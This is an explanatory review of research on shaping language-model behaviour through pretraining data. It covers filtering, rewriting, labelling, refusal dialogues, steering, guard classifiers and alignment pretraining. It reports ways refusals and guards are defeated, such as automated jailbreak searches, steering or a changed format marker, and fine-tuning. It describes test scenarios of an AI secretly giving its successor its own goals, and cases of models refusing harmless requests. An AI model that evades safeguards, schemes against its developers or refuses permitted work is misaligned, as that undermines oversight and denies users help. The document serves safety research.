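Rathi and Radford trace the objection to Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short essay on building a language model that doesn't write racist text. If a developer removes racist documents from the corpus, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the model may manage to write one because it has read plenty of other essays and arguments. Nothing in its training would lead it to treat this essay differently from any other. Wu would keep the racist documents and then use post-training to teach the model to argue against the thesis. Wu makes an admittedly very imperfect analogy to raising a child, whom parents should teach about racism rather than shelter from it.

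The argument applies to refusal in general. Post-training shows a model a limited number of requests to refuse, and the model has to generalise to requests nobody thought of. Suppose a developer trains it on a thousand refusals to help with fraud. If the model already has a concept of fraud, it can learn to refuse when fraud is the aim. If it doesn't, it has to learn some other feature the examples share, such as mentions of bank accounts. It will then turn away a customer who wants to close an account and help a fraudster who never mentions a bank.

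Even a model that has read about harm can lack a good concept of it and refuse requests based on such surface features. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, whose developers taught it about safety during pretraining, declined to design an advertisement for diapers because it wouldn't assist with anything about children's products.

Wu admits that filtering is easier than teaching behaviour, which takes good examples, usually made with human help, and requires somebody to decide what the model should do in hard cases. But Wu expects filtering to work less well as models improve, because a better model can infer what a racist essay would contain without having read one. Teaching behaviour should get easier, since better models need fewer examples.

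The objection is also weaker if a capable model can learn a new concept from a few examples, because a developer could then train it on a clean corpus and explain fraud to it afterwards. The practical question is how much worse a model performs if it first learns about harm this late.

### Filtered models make worse detectors

In an early measurement, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of two large corpora, one of them the web corpus C4. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automatic classifier, and removed those above a chosen score. They also tried removing the lowest-scoring documents instead.

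They then tested how much toxic text each model wrote and how well it detected toxic text written by others. Before each detection test, they trained the model on labelled examples from the same dataset. In the table, the change in toxic output is relative to the unfiltered model, and higher detection scores are better. DynaHate consists of examples that people wrote to fool detectors.

| Removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Detection, Social Bias Frames | Detection, ToxiGen | Detection, DynaHate round 3 | Detection, DynaHate round 4 |
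|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +16% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Nothing | 100% | | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. Detection fell by only one or two points on the two easier tests, so a model that has read little toxic text can still learn to recognise most of it from labelled examples. On the difficult examples, detection fell by 7 and 9 points, so there the labelled examples evidently didn't make up for what the model had missed in pretraining.

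Training on less text is unlikely to be the main reason detection got worse. The strictest filter removed 39 percent of the corpus, but when Longpre and colleagues filtered for writing quality instead, they removed more than half of C4 and detection improved slightly.

They also found that well-written text is not always clean. Filtering for quality raised toxic output by around 10 percent. In their other corpus, the Pile, books scored well for quality but were the most profane and toxic of the sources. Leaving the books out lowered toxic output by 6 percent and the model's detection of toxic text by about 1 percent. A developer who curates good novels will therefore include a fair amount of harmful text, which will probably make the model slightly better at recognising it.

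### How a rare concept gets tangled up with others

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the phi-1.5 team) proposed in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that clean training text might make a model harder to control because of how the model stores concepts.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. We can picture these numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, the further the point lies in the toxicity direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic. A model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

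Li and colleagues measure how badly one concept suffers from it with a quantity they call entanglement:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere.

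Three concepts in a flat plane make this easier to picture. If they are spread evenly, each lies 60 degrees from its neighbours and has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other, their entanglement rises to 0.94. The third can then sit almost at right angles to both, with an entanglement of only 0.17, so it gains room at their expense. In general, with N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept must have an entanglement of at least

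$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Entanglement matters for steering, a method that changes a model's activations while it runs. To make the output less toxic, software subtracts some multiple α of the toxicity direction v_t from the activations h. This also changes how strongly the model represents any other concept j:

$$v_j \cdot (h - \alpha v_t) = v_j \cdot h - \alpha\,(v_j \cdot v_t)$$

If the directions for toxicity and another concept have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing one unit along the toxicity direction also removes 0.9 units along the other. A developer can only steer strongly away from toxicity if its direction is fairly separate from those of other concepts.

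To find out what makes a concept entangled, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with four dimensions. Its training text came from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols according to its own rules. The model therefore had twelve patterns to represent, and the formula gives a minimum of 0.43 for twelve patterns in four dimensions. The researchers made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity.

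The rarer the source, the more entangled its patterns were. As Li and colleagues added more text from the rare source, its patterns became much less entangled, approaching the common patterns' average of about 0.8. A likely reason is that confusing two common patterns raises the loss more than confusing a common one with a rare one, so training separates the common ones first.

By analogy, a model trained on clean text may represent toxicity, but in a direction shared with something harmless and more common. The analogy is loose because the twelve artificial patterns had no meaning, whereas toxicity is related to anger and political arguments, so some overlap between their directions is appropriate.

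### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Li and colleagues then tested the idea on language models with the Olmo-1B design, which has about a billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions, as the toxic text. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percent, up to 25 percent. They trained two models for each mixture. C4 isn't perfectly clean, so even the models trained without 4chan posts had probably seen some toxic text.

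Adding 4chan text steadily improved the models' ability to detect toxicity and hardly changed their general ability. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan text.

The researchers used probes to measure entanglement indirectly, because nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real model. Each probe was a simple classifier that tried to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using only the activations from one of the model's 384 attention heads. With 25 percent 4chan data, the average probe was about one percentage point more accurate. The gain was small, but the number of heads with especially accurate probes also grew, which matters because the researchers steered only the 30 best heads.

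They then tried to make the models less toxic by instructing them in the prompt to be respectful and avoid toxic content, and by steering them at three strengths. They also used two standard kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training on pairs of responses. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity, reported here from 0 to 100. They used loss on ordinary web text to measure how much each treatment damaged the model.

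| Treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
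| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Weak steering cut its toxicity score by two thirds and the clean model's by about an eighth, and loss rose by the same small amount in both.

The instruction in the prompt gives perhaps the clearest support for Wu's argument, because it can only work if the model can connect the word "toxic" with the text it is about to write. On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 24.8 but barely changed the clean model's, which went from 31.2 to 31.0.

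Ordinary post-training gave mixed results. Preference training worked much better on the 4chan model than on the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models were less than 2 points apart, which may be due to chance, and neither was much less toxic than the clean model had been before fine-tuning.

Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output from the 4chan model but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token only about 54 percent of the probability it gave before. The clean model's loss rose by less than half as much at the same strength. This fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, according to which the 4chan model should tolerate steering better. It is fairer to compare the models' losses at similar levels of toxicity. The 4chan model reached a toxicity of 16.3 with weak steering at a loss of 2.65, while the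 clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. By that measure, the 4chan model was clearly easier to control.

Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, although they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues describe 25 percent as deliberately exaggerated and advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment.

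They also tested harmful requests, which are closer to what a deployed model has to refuse. An automated attack searched for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 such requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80 percent of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. The difference is 15 requests, which could easily be due to chance. The strongly steered 4chan model was also so impaired that some of its responses may have been too incoherent to count as harmful.

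All these models had about a billion parameters and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. 4chan is also a far more concentrated source of abuse than anything a developer would normally include. Perspective scores a text's wording, so the main results concern rude and hateful language rather than requests with a hidden purpose. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can also run it without steering, and it is then more toxic than the clean model.

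### Refusing what is unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford expected filtering to make refusal harder too, but in their experiments with medicine, one kind of filtering made it easier. They took their largest models, which had already learned to hold a conversation, and trained each one to decline medical questions that people commonly search for online and to answer ordinary requests from the Alpaca collection, from which they had removed anything medical. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

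- The model whose developers had replaced medical tokens with blanks declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered the ordinary requests.
- The model that had medical tokens in its input, but never learned to predict them, declined slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. It also answered the ordinary requests.
- The model trained without medical documents learned the wrong lesson, and declined harmless requests almost as often as medical questions.

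The last result depends partly on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model at refusing medical ones. The model trained on blanks was still the best.

Rathi and Radford suggest that to refuse medical questions, a model only has to distinguish the kind of text it was trained on from other text. That is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic, because a toxic sentence is made of words the model has seen many times in harmless contexts. Their results with two token filters fit this account. Only the filter that replaced medical words with blanks improved refusal, and it was also the one that kept those words out of the model's input altogether. Document filtering left many medical words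 in articles on other subjects, which would make medical questions harder to distinguish from the training text.

Probes trained to tell medical tokens from others did only marginally worse on the filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. A model can evidently represent that a token is medical even if it knows almost nothing about medicine.

But a token-filtered model has trouble telling one part of medicine from another. In a test on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, the researchers trained probes to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered or document-filtered ones. A developer could teach the token-filtered models to refuse all of medicine, but would struggle to make them refuse one branch and discuss another. With real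 hazards, developers usually want finer distinctions. They might want a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. A model that has read about neither may treat both as unfamiliar.

The ordinary requests in this experiment also came from areas the models had presumably read about, so we can't tell from the results whether a model trained this way would refuse harmless questions about a subject missing from its corpus, such as a new sport. It might, if it has learned to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. That would be a serious nuisance in a model trained on a small corpus, which leaves out most subjects.

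### Why knowledge and conduct respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models lacked knowledge of biological threats, noticed that their success seemed to conflict with the findings on toxicity. They also tested models from the Safety Pretraining project and found that filtering harmful text had not consistently made those models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. They speculate that a model's need to understand harm in order to avoid it applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. A model can show a propensity without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its corpus, so removing that part keeps the model from learning them.

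Their suggestion explains what a model can still do after filtering, and Rathi and Radford's account explains what it can still recognise. The two fit together because the everyday words that let a model make up an insult also make insults resemble its training text, while questions about medical facts missing from that text stand out. Filtering therefore limits a model's specialist knowledge and helps it recognise questions that call for that knowledge, but it does much less to prevent harmful conduct or help the model recognise it.

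Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It rests on comparing studies that used different models, filters and measurements. Rathi and Radford measured refusals of an openly stated topic, Longpre and colleagues measured detection after training on labelled examples, and Li and colleagues measured the toxicity of continuations. A better test would be to remove a body of knowledge and a kind of conduct from the same corpus, then train the resulting model to refuse both.

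Many real requests involve both dangerous facts and a hidden purpose. Someone who wants to poison a relative needs facts about poisons, and may present the request as research for a crime novel. A model without those facts can't help much, whether or not it recognises the real purpose. Most fraud needs no special facts, so a model that doesn't recognise the purpose of a fraudulent letter will write it.

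### Which case a written corpus resembles

No experiment has trained a refusing model on a corpus written from scratch to exclude harm, so the following is inference. If the writers leave out a subject entirely, the corpus would probably have a blank there like Rathi and Radford's. Writers can avoid the stray mentions that document filters miss, if instructed to. The subject's vocabulary would then be unfamiliar to the model, so it should be easy to teach the model to refuse the whole subject.

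On harmful conduct, a model trained on a carefully written corpus would resemble the clean models that Li and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues trained, or be worse off, since C4 contains some toxic text and such a corpus might contain hardly any. Textbooks still have to use the words "money", "trust", "urgent" and "account", and a fraudulent letter can be written with little else. The model would therefore have the vocabulary for deceit but few examples from which to learn the concept.

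Wu's prediction about capable models applies here too. Better models should learn the concept of fraud from fewer examples, so not having seen it in training would handicap them less. It would also protect them less, because they would be better at inventing fraud themselves. For specialist knowledge, the prediction that filtering becomes less effective has not come true so far. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

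A developer can always add some harmful text back to the corpus. Li and colleagues got their best results when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data, but that came to about 2 billion tokens, far more than anybody would pay people to write. They varied the amount and the proportion of 4chan text together, so their results don't show which of the two a model needs. They also used raw abuse, which is probably an inefficient way to teach a model what abuse is.

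*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) suggests that a smaller amount of safety text may be enough if it comes late in pretraining. The researchers ended pretraining with 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text drawn from data that included harmful requests, then gave the models the same post-training. On a set of unsafe requests, their measure of how far refusal had eroded was 51.2 after the web text and 35.7 after the safety text. The safety text had only 219 million distinct tokens, which a teacher model could write very cheaply, and going through it once worked just as well, with a score of 35.3.

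### Letting a separate classifier do the recognising

A developer might keep harmful text out of the main model's training and have a second model, often called a guard, check its conversations. The guard would read each request and each answer and block the harmful ones. It could be trained on as much harmful text as necessary, because it never writes anything for users. Longpre and colleagues' results support this approach. The model they trained after removing the *least* toxic documents was the best detector on all four tests. It also wrote the most toxic text of the four models in the table, but that wouldn't matter in a guard.

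The reply works best for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the guard out. Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways to get past such classifiers even on a company's servers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that guards tend to miss mildly worded requests, which the main model is also most likely to answer. In the same paper, though, training one guard on several wordings of each request raised the share it caught from 24 to 98 percent.

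A guard also can't be completely independent of what the main model knows. Rathi and Radford cite recent work in which classifiers did better when they used the main model's activations, either alongside its text or instead of it. If the main model represents deceit poorly, those activations will be less informative about deceit. This should matter less for a missing subject such as medicine, given how well the probes did.

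The guard may also define harm differently from the filter used to clean the corpus. Stranisci and colleagues give the example of a web page selling cannabis sweets, which none of their four corpus filters flagged. Two guards labelled it unsafe, and a third labelled it controversial. A developer who cleans a corpus by one standard and guards the model by another will end up with some harms that neither covers, and some harmless subjects that the model was trained on but is not allowed to discuss.

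A guard is least useful when the person asking is the victim. If someone pastes in a letter supposedly from a bank and asks whether to reply, the request is harmless, so a good guard lets it through. The main model then has to recognise the fraud itself. If it can't, it may well help the person write a reply that includes their account number.

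## Is it better to explain harm than to leave it out?

Explaining harmful material has so far worked better than leaving it out for teaching a model to refuse. In the main experiment, a model trained only on text with a perfect safety score complied with more harmful requests than a model trained on ordinary web text. A model trained on explanations and refusals complied with far fewer. But most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and further training can gradually undo the refusals.

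### One passage, four treatments

Suppose a corpus contains a forum post by a man who phones pensioners, pretends to be their grandson in trouble and asks for money. In the post, he boasts about his earnings and gives a few tips. The table shows four things a developer could do with it.

| Treatment | What the corpus then contains | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | nothing, unless other pages describe the fraud |
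| Rewriting | a lesson explaining that some criminals pose as relatives, why worried people believe them, and that it is best to hang up and ring the relative | how the fraud works, why it is wrong and how to avoid it |
| Labelling | the original post, with a marker for harmful text | how a fraudster writes, and that such writing goes with the marker |
| Refusal | a short dialogue in which someone asks for a script for such calls, and an assistant declines and gives a reason | what a request for this kind of help looks like, and how to answer it |

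A model that never sees the post can't copy it, but it may fail to warn a pensioner who describes such a call. The lesson prepares the model to give that warning. It may help less with a fraudster's own words, because it describes the trick in a teacher's voice. The model can learn to recognise the fraudster's voice from the labelled post, but it can also learn to produce it. The refusal prepares the model for people who openly ask for help with fraud, though few fraudsters ask openly.

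### How labelling came to rival deletion

In 2023, two groups showed that a developer could keep toxic text in the corpus and still get less toxic output than by deleting it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and software put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. In simplified form, an ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

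$$P(x) = P(\text{good})\,P(x\mid\text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,P(x\mid\text{bad})$$

Here x is a piece of text. Filtering removes the second term, so the model learns only from good text. With markers, the model learns from both kinds but distinguishes them. The developer then asks for good text by starting each output with the "good" marker.

The markers cut the average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the second most effective method. When Korbak and colleagues applied the same methods to personal data and badly formatted code, filtering damaged the models' general ability more than any other method did, by their main measure. Models that had the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training were more toxic than the one that had them throughout. None of the models could withstand a determined attacker. When another model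 searched for prompts that would draw out toxic text, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used plain English instead of special markers, putting sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of some passages and a corresponding warning in front of most toxic ones. They then had each model continue the same prompts 25 times each and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. On average, filtering reduced this count by 17 percent and labels reduced it by 61 percent in models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gap was similar in a model with 8.3 billion parameters. But most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left the non-toxic label out of the prompt.

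Their filtered models and their labelled models were also slightly better than the untreated ones at detecting offensive text. This doesn't fit the worry that filtering makes models poor detectors. However, the filter removed only 4 percent of the passages, and the researchers replaced them with clean text. When they removed whole toxic documents and added nothing, detection got 8 percent worse.

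Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user can defeat labelling by supplying the toxic label to ask for toxic text. This works because the model still contains the second term of the equation. As with guards, a company can block such requests only when the model runs on its own servers.

### Safety Pretraining, step by step

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined all four treatments. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic textbooks. Minder and colleagues, who later tested the released model, SafeLM, reported that it was trained on about a trillion tokens.

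A language model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller classifier first worked together to score web text from 0 to 5. A 0 means a passage is suitable for everyone, including children. Mild swearing scores 1, a call to overthrow the government 4, and violent threats 5.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons for middle-school pupils, producing more than 100 billion tokens. For variety, software chose at random between formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between parent and child. The researchers instructed Llama to keep every idea, explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive, and avoid any sentence that would encourage harm if quoted alone. They had first asked for summaries with a warning, but these left out important details.

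A model turned each passage with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and perhaps suggests an alternative. The researchers then used another prompt to turn these dialogues into short articles like those on ethics blogs. They call these articles "moral education".

Finally, they inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5 percent of the passage's length. Rates of 3 and 10 percent worked less well. As the model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations. At every step it checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one, discards the half where the marker is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

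The researchers gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing. To test whether the refusals would last, they then trained the models on school mathematics problems, because even such harmless training can erode refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after that, and how they did on nine ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

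| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with | Average on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only passages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten passages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus markers, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | |

The safe-only model was the worst of the six. *Safety Pretraining* attributes this to its lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, which is what the need-to-know objection predicts. The gap from raw text is only 5 points and could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The result still counts against deletion, because removing everything with a score above 0 is a much stricter clean-up than most developers would attempt, and it didn't help at all. The paper also warns that deletion risks a serious loss of factual knowledge, but its scores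 show little sign of one. On the trivia test, the safe-only model scored 34.6 percent, compared with 35.2 for raw text and 33.0 after adding the rewritten passages.

By the paper's own figures, the rewritten passages brought a gain of 10.2 points compared with safe text alone, the refusal dialogues 8.5 and moral education 5.1, although the paper says that moral education brought the largest gain. The researchers added the ingredients in a fixed order, so moral education might have brought a larger gain if it had come first. The refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, which consists of harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from practice at refusing rather than from understanding why something is harmful.

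After post-training but before further training on mathematics, the model trained on raw text and the one trained on the fully treated corpus both complied with few harmful requests. Treating the corpus made the refusals last through the mathematics training, but the markers had to be present from pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the model complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests after the mathematics training, nearly four times as many as when pretraining included the markers.

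### When to start explaining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused these materials to study timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models trained from the start on a mixture that included rewritten passages, refusals and, in one set of runs, markers. Others started on safe text only and switched to the mixture after 20 or 60 percent of training, or never switched.

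In ordinary use, the models that switched after 20 or 60 percent were the safest, both right after pretraining and after post-training. The model that never switched was the least safe right after pretraining. This supports the earlier finding, although the two studies share several researchers and most of their data. After further training on mathematics, the model that switched at 20 percent held up best.

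With SafeBeam, starting at the very beginning worked best, even after the models were trained on mathematics. The one exception was an automated attack that searched for strings of characters that would make the models comply. Under SafeBeam, models that had switched after 20 or 60 percent of training resisted this attack much better than the others. Without SafeBeam, timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted it.

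In ordinary use, models that got explanations early, from the beginning or after 20 percent of training, answered slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more, but a larger share of their answers was helpful. Starting early didn't reduce general ability. The models that started earliest averaged 37.2 percent on seven tests, compared with 36.1 for safe text alone, and scored 12.7 on trivia, compared with 6.0. So in this study, unlike the previous one, rewriting passages seems to have preserved facts that deletion lost.

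Sam and colleagues suggest that a model given safety lessons before it has learned much about language and the world may pick up shallow rules. Later lessons can attach to concepts it already has. SafeBeam, by contrast, needs a reliable link between the marker and unsafe text, and longer exposure strengthens that link. Consistent with this, probes separated safe from unsafe text best when the markers had been present from the start.

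This explanation is plausible but untested. Models that switched earlier were also trained on more safety text, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, although more safety text didn't consistently make a model safer. Each pretraining run took about a week on 32 chips. The reported error margins for ordinary use come from repeated sampling and don't capture how much two identical training runs might differ. The finding that some explanation is better than none is therefore more secure than the choice between 0, 20 and 60 percent.

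### Keeping the bad beginning

Rewriting a whole passage keeps the harmful version out of training, but users will still show the model harmful text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, kept the unsafe opening of a document and had another model rewrite only the next 128 tokens. The model being trained then learns to continue a bad opening with something better. In the pensioner example, it might read the first half of the fraudster's post and learn to follow it with a warning.

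The Meta researchers continued training a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters. More training on a carefully cleaned web corpus left its average safety score unchanged at 77 out of 100. Training on the rewritten endings raised the score to around 85 and barely changed the quality of the model's writing. Their full method, in which a judge model compares several endings and rewards the best, raised the score to 91.

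They also trained models from scratch, but those models' safety scores are harder to trust. A model trained on raw text scored 85, higher than the original Llama, but a judge preferred its writing to Llama's in only 1 percent of comparisons. With rewritten endings, the safety score rose to 97 and the preference rate to 2 percent. A model that writes badly may seem safe because it rarely manages to write anything harmful. In another of their experiments, a model ended up producing meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols.

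Developers can also keep the full text of a document and add safety labels to it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, a label from a small classifier follows every segment of text, marking it as safe or unsafe and naming the type of harm if there is one. After an unsafe label, the training text also includes a signal to stop. The model learns to label its own writing in the same way, so it can in principle stop partway through a harmful answer.

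Minder and colleagues ran the largest test of comments, training models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into every document their classifier rated harmful and into an equal amount of harmless text. In each comment, a speaker judges the preceding passage in the first person, according to a written set of values. The resulting models resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than models trained on untouched or filtered text did. In smaller trials, third-person comments and plain summaries slightly improved this resistance but barely improved how well the models followed the written values.

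### How deep the refusals go

The refusals in that experiment were easy to remove. Minder and colleagues steered the models away from refusing and, in a separate test, changed one marker in the conversation format. Either change broke the refusals of every model, and the models trained with comments lost the most. Training on 60,000 chemistry lessons also raised compliance with one set of harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought compliance back to about 2 percent.

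This is hard to reconcile with *Safety Pretraining*, where refusals largely survived training on mathematics. The two projects used different post-training and different lessons, so both results could hold for their own models. In the newer study, the models' choices in moral dilemmas lasted better than their refusals. Comments throughout pretraining gave those choices an advantage that persisted through training on chemistry, while comments added only at the end were enough for refusals. A developer who mainly wants refusals may therefore not need to add comments to the whole corpus.

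SafeLM also refused too much. *Safety Pretraining* had found no such problem with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, but in Minder and colleagues' tests, SafeLM refused 33 percent of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17 percent but was easier to talk into harmful answers. Much of SafeLM's caution evidently came from its post-training.

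### Whose explanation is it?

Using a model to rewrite a corpus means relying on its judgment of what is harmful and why. When Maini and colleagues were choosing a scorer, Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4, for suggesting self-harm and exposure to radiation, because the article joked about a glowing ball in the sky. Another small model gave Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3, for illegal activity. They picked a better combination of scorers, but it still rated many harmless documents as unsafe. Deleting a harmless document by mistake only removes it from the corpus, whereas rewriting it can add a false lesson, such as that Christmas worksheets are dangerous.

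The models used for rewriting can also fail. Tan and colleagues had to retrain theirs because Llama refused to rewrite unsafe text. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o was asked to make an unsafe answer safe, but left the content unchanged and added a note calling it a fictional scenario. A model trained on such examples could learn that a disclaimer makes any content acceptable.

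Labels can also pass on toxicity classifiers' bias against marginalised groups, as Prabhumoye and colleagues concede. Their method keeps those groups' writing in the corpus but puts a warning in front of some of it, so asking the model for non-toxic text will presumably suppress some dialects too.

Explanation is also the wrong approach for some material. Maini and colleagues told their rewriter to retain as much knowledge as possible, which is sensible for a page about fraud or the Holocaust but not for one about growing a virus. Sam and colleagues say dangers such as biological weapons probably need additional measures. Leaving material out works fairly well for specialist knowledge, so a developer writing a corpus from scratch could omit laboratory procedures and still explain cruelty and deceit at length.

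The explanations needn't take up much of the corpus. Minder and colleagues' comments made up about 0.55 percent of their training text. The same share of a corpus the size of phi-1.5's would be about 120 million words, which people could write for $12 million at 10 cents a word. People would then make the judgements, although nobody has tested whether comments written by people work better than a model's.

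## Can writing about well-behaved AI improve how a model behaves?

Adding text about well-behaved AI makes a model much more likely to choose the responsible action on written test questions, even when that text is only about 1 percent of the corpus. Adding this text works better than removing text about badly behaved AI. But the benefit shrinks or disappears on tests that look less like the added text. In one experiment, 164 conflicting examples in later training reversed the benefit.

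### Where a model gets its idea of an AI

When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model has to predict what an AI assistant would do next. It bases that prediction mainly on what its training data says about AIs. On the web, that includes discussion of films about murderous computers, news about chatbots, and many arguments about whether AI will escape human control. A model that has learned to predict deceit from AIs might then behave deceitfully when prompted to act as one.

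*Alignment Pretraining* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, and calls a base model's tendency to behave well or badly in a given role its alignment prior. If the hypothesis is right, whoever writes a corpus can supply a better character for the model to play. The self-aware AI in phi-1.5's continuation, which wanted to understand people, was an early hint of this.

Sceptics think the hypothesis misses the main danger. More power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so a capable one has a reason to seek power whether or not it has read stories about evil AI. Both sides could be right about different systems. Stories should have the most influence on a model that is imitating a character, and less on one that works out for itself how to achieve its goals.

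### Four corpora that differ only in what they say about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a filter removed any document that mentioned a term like "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This cut 9.3 percent of the pretraining text.

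Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents include news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries. In each, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the bad option or the good one. In many of the documents where the AI takes the good option, it considers the bad one before rejecting it.

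To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The researchers asked every question in eight formats and counted how often the model picked the bad action. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the researchers had used them to generate the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

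The table also shows results for adding the synthetic text only in a final billion tokens of training. Every model had the same post-training, and the last column shows results with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
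| As found on the web | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
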